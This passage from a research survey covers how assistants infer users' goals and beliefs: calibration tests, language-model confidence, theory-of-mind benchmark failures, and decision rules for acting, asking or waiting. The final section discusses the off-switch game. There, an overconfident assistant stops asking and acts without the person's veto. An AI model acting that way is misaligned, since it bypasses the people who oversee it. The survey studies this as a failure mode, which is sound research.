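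Sometimes the gap comes from how the network combines evidence. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that average the features of all their observations, which loses information needed to estimate uncertainty correctly. In the paper's tests, each doubling of the data reduced the gap by about 43% with averaging, and by about 70% when the network also averaged the products of features. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) offers a test that separates failures in summarising the evidence from failures in inference from the summary.

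A gap can also affect combinations of quantities even when each quantity looks fine by itself. *CogFormer* (2026) describes a network that fits whole families of psychological models. The network's calibration errors were minimal, but a more sensitive test still showed differences in its joint posteriors. An assistant that infers goals and beliefs together could have the same problem. Suppose there are only two possible cases, each equally likely: the user wants disk space and is wrong about the folder's size, or the user wants to abandon the project and is right about the size. A network that assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations of goal and belief gets the separate probabilities for the goal and the belief right, but it assigns half its total probability to combinations that never occur.

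### Testing whether learned posteriors are overconfident

Simulation-based calibration tests a learned posterior without needing the exact one. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and has the network produce, say, 1,000 samples from its posterior. The true value has a rank from 1 to 1,001 among those samples, and over many repetitions every rank should be equally common. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls near or beyond their edges too often, and a chart of the ranks is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the chart has a hump in the middle.

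A related test measures coverage, or how often the network's 95% region contains the true value. Hermans and colleagues ran it on seven problems, including queues, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves, using about 1,000 to 131,000 training simulations. Every method was overconfident in at least one setting. The overconfidence was usually worse with fewer simulations, but even training with the largest number didn't guarantee that a method would avoid it.

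Amortized methods tended to be more cautious than methods that worked on one case at a time, and testing them took much less computation. A coverage study took about 200 days of processor time for an amortized method and 2,800 for the others, which had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations. This lets a designer check a trained network on thousands of simulated users before release and correct its probabilities if they are off.

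Newer networks can do well on these tests. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports posteriors that pass two of them, with almost no sign of overconfidence. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) found mild overconfidence in 200 oscillator test cases. Overconfidence is therefore common in learned posteriors but avoidable.

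Hermans and colleagues found that averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, although the average could still be overconfident. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) adds a training penalty that discourages overconfident estimates, and finds the results often well calibrated or slightly underconfident. Delaunoy also tests Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about the network's own parameters and can help when simulations are scarce.

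Like calibration error, coverage can't show whether a posterior is useful, since a network that always returned the prior would pass. The tests also depend on the simulator being right, so they can't detect a misspecified model of the user. Nearly all this evidence comes from the sciences, and the papers on ToMnet, MindZero and the nested-reasoning networks report no comparable test of inferences about people's goals.

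### Probabilities from language models

When the network is a language model, an assistant can prompt it for a probability or read one from its next-token probabilities, and the two can differ a lot. On the calibration questions in *CogBattery* (2026), 54 language models averaged 65.9% accuracy and 85.9% confidence, compared with 72.2% and 79.3% for people, but only 21 of the models were both less accurate and more confident than people.

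The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to which of their answers were right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, stated confidence scored 0.573 and people scored 0.714. Token probabilities scored 0.705 in the 48 models that allowed the comparison. An assistant that asks only for stated confidence therefore ignores useful information in the token probabilities. But *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* warns that typos and text length can shift these probabilities.

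A model's uncertainty can also track how much people disagree without its answers reflecting what they want. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten small models 2,998 survey questions. In every model, the best measures of token uncertainty correlated above 0.5 with disagreement among human respondents, but the models' rankings of the answers matched people's preferences no better than chance. Such a model could help an assistant detect that a request is ambiguous but would be a poor source of priors for what the user meant.

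Post-training seems to make calibration worse. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. It also cites work that attributes the change to reward models that favour confident answers regardless of quality. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names right-or-wrong scoring as another cause.

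Scoring answers only as right or wrong can harm calibration. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting uncertainty, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, does depend on stated confidence. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40. Training to minimize this penalty therefore encourages the model to state its uncertainty accurately.

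Post-training can also narrow the range of goals that a sampler gets from a language model. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that each stage of alignment training reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. They also describe models that give the correct probability of heads for a coin, 0.7, but don't produce heads at that rate when prompted to simulate flips. The shared-control robot weights goals by how often its language model suggests them, so it could have both problems, and its coverage formula wouldn't detect them. If all 20 suggestions were to open the oven, coverage would be 1.0, the maximum, however many other things the person might want.

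Designers can correct some of this miscalibration afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust a model's confidence using questions with known answers, then rewrite its reply to include a suitable phrase such as "probably". This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment. The questions had factual answers, and known answers about what users wanted are harder to collect.

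### Belief updates during a conversation

A calibrated first guess is not much use if the assistant then overreacts to each new remark. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, by giving them evidence one piece at a time. In the simplest task, a model watched coin flips and predicted the next one. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule puts the probability of heads at (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which is 0.67 after seven heads in ten flips. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

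In another task, closer to an assistant's work, the models saw 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types, then had to infer the type and predict a new rating. The table shows how far the smallest and largest models' answers were from the exact answer, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
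| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger model's inferences about the user were more accurate, but its probabilities for what the user would do were further from the correct ones. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the exact calculation used full rating distributions and the models were given only averages. That difference can't explain why the error grew with model size.

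The models showed a similar weakness with simulated patients. The strongest assigned a probability of about 0.80 to a patient's true way of reporting symptoms, such as exaggerating or playing them down. But even with patients who reported accurately, the models labelled between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. When models discussed a social conflict with the person who had described it, they also gave a lower probability that this person was at fault than when they read the same facts without a conversation.

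These are Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, much less capable than those of late 2026, and the tests used token probabilities without written reasoning. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs moved in the right direction as evidence got stronger and correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors. But correlation doesn't rule out overreaction, since beliefs that always move twice as far as they should can still correlate perfectly with the right ones.

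### From single steps to a whole interaction

An assistant that is calibrated at every step can still be wrong about its chance of completing the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two steps that depend on one coin flip. The same thing can happen when two steps depend on a user's goal. Suppose there is an even chance that a programmer is keeping a project or abandoning it, and a coding assistant makes two edits. The assistant is calibrated if it gives each edit a 0.5 chance of being right, and multiplying these gives a 0.25 chance that both are right. But the true chance is 0.5 if both edits are right only when the programmer is keeping the project, and zero if one is right only when the programmer is keeping it and the other only when the programmer is abandoning it.

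In practice, the compounding of small errors may matter more than this dependence between steps. If an assistant claims 0.95 confidence at each of four independent steps but is right 80% of the time, it will claim 0.81 for the whole task and succeed 41% of the time, so its error grows from 0.15 to 0.40. Lin and colleagues found similar growth when models answered chains of four unrelated questions, with calibration errors rising from 0.16 to 0.20 per question to 0.36 to 0.53 per chain. In one condition they could separate the causes, and overconfidence at each step contributed about ten times as much as dependence between steps.

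An average over all steps can also hide errors in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues had a language model answer 300 questions by looking up articles and estimate at each step the probability that its final answer would be right. On average, its estimates were 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high by the sixth. One likely reason is that only difficult questions take that many steps. The model succeeded on 77% of the questions it finished in three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Correcting all the estimates with one formula reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An assistant's developers should therefore check calibration separately for early and late turns.

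On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the older 32-billion-parameter model. But its calibration error was nearly twice as large, at 0.248 compared with 0.125.

### Why accuracy can hide the loss

Accuracy depends only on which goal the assistant ranks first, so it doesn't change when the assistant exaggerates its confidence. Raising the folder example's posterior probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.07, 0.77 and 0.15. Freeing disk space is still the top guess and is still right 45% of the time, but the assistant now gives it a probability of 0.77.

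Another common measure, the average probability given to the true goal, favours overconfidence. Suppose there are two possible goals and the assistant's top guess is right 70% of the time. If it states probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, matching its accuracy, the true goal gets an average of 0.58. If it states 0.95 and 0.05, the average rises to 0.68. The average of 0.74 for CLIPS, the assistant that combined words and actions, is therefore good evidence that it often found the right goal but little evidence of whether its probabilities were calibrated.

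The table groups the studies of inferring goals and beliefs by the main results they report. Some appear more than once.

| Main measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Distance from an exact posterior | Jha and colleagues on nested reasoning; Tsvilodub and colleagues; Samanta and colleagues |
| Probability given to the true goal | CLIPS; open-ended SIPS |
| Agreement with people's judgments | Maze experiments; CLIPS; LIRAS; both versions of SIPS |
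| Accuracy | SIPS; AutoToM; ROTE; ToMnet; MindZero on questions; models trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
| Speedup or task performance | MindZero's household and grid helpers; CLIPS; the shared-control robot |

None of these metrics measures calibration error. The one in the first row comes closest, and it can reveal changes that accuracy misses, such as the effect of extra particles in the nested-reasoning tests. *Who Knows What* (2026), a method for answering questions about people's mental states, uses "calibration" differently, to mean how strongly each piece of evidence counts, and it reports its results as accuracies.

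Measuring calibration directly takes many cases. A researcher needs about 140 independent guesses made at 0.90 confidence to estimate how often such guesses are right to within 5 percentage points. MindZero's household test had 16 episodes, and the steps within an episode share a goal, so they aren't independent. With simulated users, researchers can run as many cases as they need, and they know each user's goal because they chose it. Real users seldom confirm afterwards what they wanted, so researchers would have to ask them to get calibration data.

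## Whether learned inference fails on unfamiliar users and situations

A planner works out afresh what a person with each goal would do, whereas a trained network relies on patterns in its training examples. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, cues that predict mental states in the training data but not in general. A network that has learned a shortcut may do well on test questions from the same source as its training data but misread a user whose situation doesn't fit the pattern.

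In a well-known false-belief story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. A network can predict that Sam expects chocolate by working out what she has seen and what she would conclude from it, or by applying the rule "people believe the label", which takes no account of Sam. The two methods agree whenever the bag is opaque. If 990 of 1,000 training stories have opaque bags, the rule is right 99% of the time, and learning to track what Sam can see would raise the network's accuracy by only one percentage point.

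### Altered stories, then and now

By early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved theory-of-mind stories about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of the stories and measured how much probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the original answer, which was now wrong. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box.

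| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is moving the cat | 97% |
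| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on details that should not matter. In the transparent-bag version of the story, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, with a probability of 58%, when it completed a sentence about which food Sam loves eating. An accidental extra space in the story switched its answer back to chocolate.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, and nobody should call it 99% competent at multiplication.

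Some of the mistakes may not have been about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story one step at a time. They concluded that models often miss the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) instead describes the failing systems as fixating on the most recent or most salient signal. That fits Ullman's observation that GPT-3.5 was especially easy to mislead when Sam read the label at the end of the story. An assistant that misses inferences about what people see would misjudge what its user can see on the screen, while one that fixates on recent signals would give too much weight to the user's latest message.

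Newer models do much better on most of these changes. de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for seven of the eight, since models may have trained on the published ones. On five kinds of change, including the transparent bag and the trusted friend, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini scored between 85% and 100% when they reasoned before answering. On the other two, in which someone moves an object that is on top of a container or inside a transparent one, GPT-5 scored 25% and the other models scored zero.

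It is odd that a model would understand a transparent bag but not a transparent box. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the stories the models failed require the reader to picture the scene. The models may also have given the usual answer to a familiar plot, as Claude did with the flower on the chest. The usual answer is easier to defend, though, if a story doesn't say that the owner looks around before searching. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

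Models may solve the original stories without relying on a memorised template. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that they assemble their answers from reusable parts, one of which detects divergence in general, not just divergence involving minds. Reusable parts should carry over to new situations better than a memorised plot would, but they could still fail when the model misses the fact that creates or removes the divergence, such as a lid being made of clear plastic.

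### Training small models on theory-of-mind questions

An assistant that must respond quickly may have to run on a small model, and developers have tried to give small models theory of mind through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format. They trained it on up to three benchmarks: HiToM's stories about moved objects, FANToM's conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM's tricky stories. The table shows accuracy for the model trained on all three and for the same model before this training, prompted to think step by step.

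| Test | Used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | Yes, except fourth-level questions | 44.4% | 81.2% |
| FANToM, yes-or-no questions | Yes | 27.0% | 92.0% |
| ExploreToM | Yes | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| FANToM, listing who knows something | No | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| OpenToM, a separate set of stories | No | 59.2% | 59.4% |

The two FANToM rows are the most revealing because both kinds of question concern the same type of conversation and depend on the same facts about who was present. If the model had learned to track what each speaker knew, it should have been able both to say whether one person knew something and to list everyone who did.

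Results on HiToM also suggest that the model learned a shortcut. Before training, it scored lower on nested beliefs than on simple ones, with 65.8% at the first level and 34.2% at the fourth. After training on the first three levels, it scored 73.3% at the first level and 94.2% at the fourth, which was not in its training. A model trained only on fourth-level questions fell to 35.0% on first-level ones. Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model found patterns in the story templates. This is more plausible because You and colleagues later found flaws in HiToM's fourth-level questions.

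Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from HiToM-style stories and ExploreToM, then tested them on ToMi, a benchmark they had left out of the training. Scores on ToMi rose from 54.9% to 81.1% for a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs, and from 47.8% to 80.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. ToMi's stories, like HiToM's, come from a script that moves people between rooms and objects between containers, while OpenToM's are longer narratives written by a language model. Both results may therefore mean that training transfers to similar stories and not much further.

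Lu and colleagues also found that the larger models' written reasoning still followed what the characters believed, and that it improved with training. GPT-4.1 rated the long-input model's reasoning on fourth-level questions at 0.52 out of 1 before training and 0.72 afterwards. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on those questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when the researchers gave it that reasoning with the conclusions removed, so the text contained usable information about who believed what.

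In models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the reasoning became shorter as accuracy rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The smallest models often just repeated the final answer or the prompt. Training models to copy the right answers, without any reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning, but the models lost nearly all their ability to do school mathematics.

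Short answers suit a user who is waiting, but they omit the reasoning a developer could read to find out whether the model is tracking beliefs or matching templates. The developer can't tell from an accuracy score either if the test stories are the same kind as those used in training.

Rewarding something other than the final answer may help. Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives with what the character does. This method outperformed prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and free-form reasoning on four benchmarks. Rules written by models with at least 3 billion parameters also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, which suggests that the rules captured more than shortcuts usable only by the model that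 wrote them.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

All these tests use direct questions about what a character believes, but users rarely ask an assistant what they themselves believe. BASIS, the benchmark that includes the programmer in the wrong Python environment, tests whether a model takes the user's belief into account when the user only asks for help.

Ruan and colleagues built 390 cases from existing datasets: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about teaching, 100 about software and 70 about culture. For each, they took the true situation and the user's background from the source data. A language model then wrote what the user had observed, a mistaken belief that would follow from it, and a request based on that belief. It also wrote ten turns of the user's earlier attempts. The tested model receives the observation and the request, and sometimes part of that history.

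The researchers first asked the model for the user's belief and for a solution in separate calls, so the request for a solution didn't mention beliefs. They then asked it, in one call, to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. A second language model marked each answer against a checklist. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, belief inferred first | Same, with ten turns of history |
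|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Belief scores are higher than solution scores throughout, but the two are graded on different checklists, so the gap doesn't show that a model inferred the user's belief correctly and then failed to use that inference. Better evidence is that telling the model to infer the belief first raised the solution score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and subject. The exceptions were Claude on preferences, where the score fell from 31.9 to 27.5, and the smaller Qwen model on software, where it barely changed.

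General reasoning did not have the same effect. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol only to think step by step, its average score rose slightly, from 24.4 to 26.0. When they gave some models beliefs and backgrounds from other cases, average scores fell, so the benefit depends on having the right belief, not just on having more text about the user.

In one culture case, a Western home cook is trying to make hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, as one would a stock cube. InternLM, a small open model, accepted the premise and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce and doesn't belong in the pot. Assuming that the user has described the problem correctly is a useful shortcut when the user knows the subject, but it fails when they don't.

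In BASIS, however, the user is mistaken in every case, so a model that nearly always assumed an error, as o3-mini did at high effort, would do well, even if it would annoy the many users who had made none. Some of the gain from telling models to infer beliefs could come from the hint that the user's belief matters. Qwen3.8-27B, which did the marking, was also one of the six models tested, although its marks agreed with human markers' on 83% to 87% of a sample.

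Earlier turns helped far more than the instruction did. With belief inference, GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score rose from 37.5 with no history to 60.4 after five turns and 68.4 after ten. Part of this gain comes from what the extra turns reveal about the technical problem, rather than from a better understanding of the user. An assistant is most likely to misread someone at the start of a conversation, when it has the least information about them.

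### Intent, wording and unspoken thoughts

Users can also be unfamiliar in how they phrase things. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose that a model understands intent if its answers stay the same when only the wording changes and differ when the user's purpose does. Ullman's altered stories tested the second half of this, since each one changed a fact that should have changed the answer. To measure both halves, they divide the variance in a model's answers into three parts:

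total variance = variance due to intent + variance due to wording + leftover randomness

Suppose an assistant recommends a nightly hotel budget to travellers who want either a cheap room or a comfortable one. Travellers who write bluntly get an average of $60 for cheap and $160 for comfortable, while those who write chattily get $140 and $240. A chatty traveller who wants a cheap room therefore gets nearly the same advice as a blunt one who wants comfort. With four groups of equal size, intent contributes a variance of 2,500 and wording 1,600. If repeating an identical message gives answers with a variance of 900, then intent accounts for 50% of the total variance, wording for 32% and random variation for 18%.

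Kunievsky and Evans reworded each prompt by translating it through a series of other languages and back into English. They tested five Llama and Gemma models on health, finance, travel, logistics and social planning. Intent usually explained more of the variance in larger models, but the improvement was uneven and often small, and larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Increasing model size reduced the leftover randomness more reliably than it reduced the influence of phrasing.

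The measure tests consistency, not correctness, so a model that misunderstood every version of a request in the same way would score well. Wording can also be evidence about a user, because a curt message may come from someone in a hurry. Translated prompts only partly represent the users most likely to be unfamiliar to a model, such as people writing in a second language or about a trade with its own vocabulary.

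Researchers often have to guess what users meant because the users weren't asked. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs real conversations with AI systems with the users' own reports of what they were thinking. These thoughts contained information that the messages did not, and leading language models found them hard to infer. Giving a model the thoughts improved its predictions of what users did next. This is some of the best evidence that models have difficulty inferring the thoughts of real users as well as those of characters in invented stories. Data like this could also provide the calibration tests that the studies of goal inference lack.

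Participants' reports of their own thoughts are a limited record of their mental states. People who know they will have to report their thoughts may think more clearly or take firmer positions than usual, and they can report only what they are aware of. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and resembled frequent AI users, so they may be the kind of users already best represented in models' training data.

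### People take short cuts too

People also infer mental states quickly and imperfectly. In 2009 the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for doing this. One is fast and takes little effort, but it tracks only simple things, such as what someone has seen and where they last saw it. The other can represent any belief a person could describe, but it is slow and takes attention away from whatever else they are doing. Psychologists still disagree about whether the fast system deals with mental states at all.

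Experiments on time pressure suggest that people often begin with their own point of view and then correct it. Epley and colleagues (2004) found that participants made more self-centred judgments about how others would see things when hurried, and fewer when they had an incentive to be accurate. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) cites further evidence that thinking about other minds takes time and energy, and adds that people who are cooperating can often rely on shared norms and do little of it. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) argues that human biases are partly useful because they reduce the computation needed to predict what others will think and do.

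If people manage with fast methods that make predictable errors, then predictable errors in a network don't prove that its learned inferences are useless. The comparison with people also suggests that a system's failure under a tight time limit may be weak evidence of what it can do with more time.

Language models can make different errors from people. Hurried people tend to assume that others share their knowledge. Language models can make a similar error, answering from the full story instead of from what the character has seen, which Qian and colleagues call perspective leakage. But GPT-3.5 made the opposite error when it attributed to Sam a false belief about the contents of a transparent bag, a belief she had no reason to hold. A designer who checked only for human-like mistakes would miss this error.

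A network may also fail to detect when a request calls for slower, more deliberate inference. Wagner and colleagues split theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to consider another mind and drawing the right conclusions. They found that GPT-4o was nearly perfect at stating how many levels of belief a benchmark question required. Such questions make the first step easy because their wording makes clear that beliefs matter. Requests in BASIS lack that cue, and the gain from a simple instruction suggests that models often skip the first step unless prompted to take it.

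Ullman also argues that passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence of understanding beliefs in a machine than in a child. Other evidence about how children think supports the conclusion that a child who passes understands beliefs. A machine may have reached the same answer by a different method, which could fail where a child's would not.

### Whether explicit models do any better

Explicit models can also fail when users depart from their assumptions. CLIPS pursued the wrong goal with high confidence when a player acted inefficiently, and a model with a fixed list of goals can't represent any others. Wagner and colleagues point out that most formal models also assume that people reason about other minds to a fixed depth, although that depth changes during an interaction. In the flight-booking experiments, the networks handled real people's inconsistent choices better than the exact inference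 program used to train them.

The two kinds of failure differ mainly in how easily a developer can find them. A developer can read an explicit model, notice that it has no goal for copying a project to another computer, and add one. To find a shortcut in a network, a developer has to guess which cue the network is using and write cases that break the shortcut, as Ullman did. Pairing the cases makes this more efficient. The rule "people believe the label" scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of opaque and transparent bags, but zero if a model gets credit only for answering both versions of a story correctly. Developers could use the same method to find out why ToMnet never predicted that a driver would honk at someone who hadn't noticed a car.

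Broader training may also close part of the gap, depending on what is broadened. Sarangi and Salam's model learned from three benchmarks but gained nothing on a fourth, perhaps because the reward depended almost entirely on the final answer. Ruan and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for identifying the user's belief and background as well as for solving the problem. They trained it on 6,522 cases about software, teaching and preferences, with none about culture. With ten turns of history, its solution score on culture cases rose from 24.8 to 33.8, about as much as on the subjects it had trained on.

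In one software case, a developer asked to have the file paths of some security certificates rewritten, because a database tool was rejecting the connection. The untrained model rewrote the paths. The trained model identified the developer's belief that the paths were at fault, but found that the certificate settings were never reaching the tool. The researchers picked this example afterwards because the contrast was clear. The culture cases also came from the same process as the training cases, and the user was mistaken in every one. They therefore tested the model on an unfamiliar subject, but not on an unfamiliar kind of user, such as one who was right.

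## What miscalibrated inferences do to decisions to help, ask or hold back

A wrong guess about a user matters only if it changes what the assistant does. If a robot would fetch a plate whether the table is for two people or four, confusing the two does no harm. But when an assistant is deciding whether to empty a programmer's download cache, a modest error in one probability can reverse the decision.

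### From a posterior to an action

The usual rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals the user might have:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal | evidence) × cost of that action if the user has that goal

In the folder example, the posterior was 0.25 for reinstalling a broken package (A), 0.45 for freeing disk space (B) and 0.30 for abandoning the project (C). Suppose the assistant has deleted the folder and must decide what to do next. The figures below are invented and show the programmer's lost time in minutes.

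| Next action | Cost under A | Cost under B | Cost under C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a fresh copy | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Empty the download cache | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Stop there | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |

Emptying the cache is the best action for the most probable goal, but it has the highest expected loss because it would do so much harm to a programmer who wants to reinstall. Under the rule, the assistant should stop.

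If the assistant exaggerates its confidence and uses the probabilities 0.07, 0.77 and 0.15, as in the previous section, it estimates an expected loss of 1.0 minute for emptying the cache and 2.5 minutes for stopping, so it empties the cache. The true expected loss from emptying the cache is still 3.1 minutes, a minute more than from stopping.

CLIPS, the assistant that combines words and actions, uses this rule. In one of its game problems, the player asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The robot unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, which helps the player reach either goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this safe assistance, and it depends on the assistant treating both goals as possible.

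### Why the rule sees no value in a question

An action's score includes the effects of everything that happens afterwards, which depends on what the assistant learns along the way. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a series of decisions in which something important, here the user's goal, stays hidden. Exact solutions are usually too hard to compute, so CLIPS uses an approximation called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP scores each action as if the user's goal will become known right after it, so the planner only has to work out each action's score for each known goal.

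This makes asking a question look like a waste of time. Suppose that asking the programmer "Do you want a fresh copy, or more space?" takes half a minute and always reveals the goal. The assistant can then choose the action that has zero cost for that goal, so the total cost of asking is 0.5, far below 2.1. But the assistant could also wait silently for a few seconds, at a cost of 0.1. QMDP assumes that the goal will be known after the next step either way, so it scores waiting at 0.1 and asking at 0.5, and the assistant waits. If the programmer does nothing in the meantime, the assistant learns nothing, so it repeats the calculation and waits again.

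*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that planners of this type have no reason to gather information, because they assume either that the uncertainty can't change or that it will disappear by itself. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the resulting behaviour inherently sub-optimal.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) makes a good case for using QMDP in robots that share control with a person. It argues that the person's constant input supplies the evidence without any questions. The method is also fast enough to react to that input, and people would probably find repeated questions frustrating. A later version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), acknowledges that the method does poorly when the robot has to seek information actively. A chat assistant often has to do this,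 since a user who has sent a request usually just waits for the reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that CLIPS would need to consider what it might learn when planning before it could ask useful questions.

### What it is worth to let the person decide

The best-known calculation of what an assistant gains by consulting someone comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The person knows U and allows the action only if it would do some good. A robot designed to do what is best for the person has a reason to wait, because the person will block the action exactly when it would do harm. The off switch works like any other veto,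 including a user's "no" to a question.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

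The same calculation works for a bell-shaped belief. Suppose the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If it doesn't ask, the best it can expect is μ when μ is positive, or 0 from doing nothing when μ is negative. If it asks, the person turns every negative value into 0, which leaves an average of:

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. When μ is positive, subtracting μ gives the gain from asking. Since 1 − Φ(x) equals Φ(−x), the result simplifies to:

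gain = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

The curve is symmetrical, so the formula also holds when μ is negative. A more general result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduces to this formula when the person never makes a mistake. The table shows the gain when the assistant expects the action to be worth 1.

| Assistant's uncertainty (σ) | Chance the person would object | Gain from asking | Worth asking at a cost of 0.1? |
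|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | No |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | No |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | Yes |

An assistant that uses a σ of 0.5 when it should use 2 stops asking, because it estimates only a 2% chance that the person will object. The actual chance is 31%. Acting without asking is worth 1.0 on average, while asking would be worth 1.30 after subtracting a penalty of 0.1, so overconfidence loses 0.30 per decision.

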